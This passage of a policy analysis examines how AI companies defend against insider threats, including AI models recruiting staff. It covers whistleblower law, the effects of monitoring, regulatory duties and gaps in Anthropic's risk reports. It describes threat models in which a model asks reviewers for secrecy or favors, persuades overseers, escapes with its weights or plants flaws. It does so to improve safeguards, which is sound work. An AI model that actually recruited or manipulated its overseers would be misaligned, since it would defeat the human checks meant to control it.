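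The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so a product engineer approached by an AI might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A single odd request from a model may also fall short of the law's threshold of a "specific and substantial danger", although early reports of such requests are the most useful. The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act, and those rules also cover contractors and former staff.

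An employee may also criticize the company in public without revealing any secrets. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in August 2026 and wrote on X that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this". He wanted to inform the public from outside the company, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026). A program that treated such views as a warning sign would put many of the company's safety researchers under suspicion.

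The company can distinguish spies from whistleblowers by investigating employees' conduct and not their complaints. If an employee copies model weights, the security team should act whatever the reason. If an employee writes to a regulator, the team should need an independent lawyer's approval before reading the message or trying to identify the sender. Spies might pretend to be whistleblowers, but the team could still investigate what they copied.

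### What monitoring does to staff

In 2022 Siegel, König and Lazar pooled the results of earlier research on electronic monitoring at work. Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied with their jobs and slightly more stressed, with correlations of about 0.1, and they performed no better. They were also slightly more likely to behave in ways that harmed their employer. The research mostly concerned ordinary jobs, where monitoring checks how well people work, but it gives little support to the idea that closer monitoring makes people more loyal.

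For recruitment by AI, the greater danger is that staff stop reporting. Suppose staff would report 10% of an AI's attempts to recruit them, but intrusive monitoring makes them distrust the security team so much that they report only 5%. The monitoring would then have to catch more than 5% of attempts just to make up for the lost reports, which could be difficult if the AI's requests look like ordinary work.

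Monitoring the AI's half of the conversation would damage trust less than monitoring employees. Software can search for messages in which a model asks for secrecy, offers rewards or requests permissions, without building a profile of any employee. If it finds one, the team can start by asking the employee what happened. This approach wouldn't catch spies, so a company would still need to monitor people to some extent, but it could limit that to what they do with sensitive systems.

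Monitoring can also discriminate unintentionally. Software that flags calls abroad or work at unusual hours will tend to flag immigrants and parents of young children. Even a company that avoids explicit nationality rules like those in the 2026 dispute over foreign staff could end up with a similar result.

Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 staff hold visas, and that 100 of the 250 false alarms concern them. Then 10% of visa holders are wrongly suspected, compared with 3.75% of everyone else. The company would notice only if it compared the rates, which an outside auditor could require it to do. Clear rules about conduct would also protect innocent staff and let colleagues report real warning signs without fearing that they were acting on prejudice, as some of Nidal Hasan's colleagues feared.

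Privacy law may prevent some monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict laws on background checks, personal data and biometric records such as fingerprints. They also haven't settled how to screen non-citizens and staff outside the United States to an equivalent standard.

### Duties about spies and duties about AI

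AI companies have some legal duties to guard against insiders, but these focus much more on stolen models than on recruited staff. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover risks from models the company uses internally, including models that get around oversight. Developers must follow their plans, but neither law sets a minimum standard for them, according to the guide to risk reporting. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific, but it binds only companies that have signed it.

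| Rule or commitment | Theft or sabotage by people | Recruitment of staff by an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Explain how the company protects unreleased model weights | Explain how it manages models that get around oversight, which could include recruiting the overseers |
| EU Code of Practice | Protect against insider threats | Treat models that steal their own weights or commit sabotage as insider threats, with no explicit mention of recruitment |
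| Draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues (voluntary) | Follow detailed controls on vetting, monitoring and access | Nothing specific yet |

A company could meet a duty to prevent theft with locked rooms and background checks while doing nothing about an AI that asks its reviewers for favors. The duty to manage models that get around oversight comes closest to covering an AI recruiting staff, since persuading an overseer is one way around oversight. But a company might read that duty as covering only technical problems, such as models that break out of test environments or hide their reasoning.

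The guide also shows how two separate assessments can both miss recruitment. It has companies argue separately that their models won't misbehave alone and that their employees won't misuse the models. Each argument considers means, motive and opportunity. Both could look sound if a model had a motive to release its weights but no permission, and an engineer had permission but no motive. Together, the model and the engineer would have everything they needed. The guide's diagram allows for both threats at once, so a company could add a third argument about the combination.

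### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can learn very little about a company's insider defenses from what it publishes, which is fairly reasonable because a public description of who gets vetted and what triggers an alarm would help a spy avoid detection. The guide proposes that developers report these details to regulators in a confidential annex. The annex would cover vetting, violations of security rules, the number of people with each kind of access, and tests by mock insiders. It would also describe training against manipulation and coercion, and any confidential channel for employees who think they are targets.

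Companies and regulators would have to keep this annex away from AI systems as well as spies. The guide recommends that companies consider, when deciding what to redact, whether a misbehaving model might read the published version. A regulator who used the developer's chatbot to summarize the confidential annex could reveal the details to the suspected recruiter. The guide also acknowledges that the usefulness of reporting depends on how well the regulator can judge what it receives.

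Outside auditors could check more than a regulator who only reads reports. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the Trump administration that each will hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by December 31, 2026. The auditors and teams are to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also agreed to announce controls that detect models accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. An independent committee of each board will aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review whether the company is keeping its commitments.

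None of these milestones mentions staff whom an AI might recruit. An auditor could therefore check every model without asking whether any had approached a reviewer. But the companies could easily widen the auditor's task, and the board committees could also receive reports about executives.

A careful risk assessment can easily leave out staff, as Anthropic's risk reports show. The February *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether a model might manipulate an organization's "systems or decision-making", which would presumably involve manipulating people. It then examines eight specific routes to disaster, such as planting flaws in code, poisoning training data and escaping with the weights. One involves influencing decisions in major governments, but none involves recruiting or manipulating Anthropic's own staff. The April update on Mythos Preview examines six routes and doesn't include recruitment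 either.

In both documents, Anthropic argues that these routes, together with others that involve similar risks and safeguards, cover the vast majority of the danger. Recruitment is a difficult case for this argument because some of the safeguards are people, and they offer much less protection if the model can win some of them over. In the April update, Anthropic relies on employees to notice unexplained use of its AI chips. The February report lists changes that would undermine its conclusions, including a risky use of a new model in which fewer than 25 technical staff could meaningfully see its behavior.

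Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) again uses eight routes and argues in one section that its threat analysis is sufficient. None of its headings mentions recruiting or manipulating staff, although a broader section could discuss it. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviews the risk assessment in the report. Such a review may find mistakes, but it can't provide independent assurance about Claude.

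The reports can also overlook people who are not employees. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work, and the route stayed open for several weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the February assessment had not considered the platforms where these contractors worked. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed that month from "very low" to "low".

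An outside review can miss the same things if the reviewers see only what the company wrote. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the AI evaluation organization METR, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

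METR has much better access in a separate investigation of incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during security tests. Anthropic agreed to give it a wide range of transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks. An auditor with similar access could privately ask reviewers whether a model had told them to keep a secret, then check whether the company had recorded every case they said they had reported.
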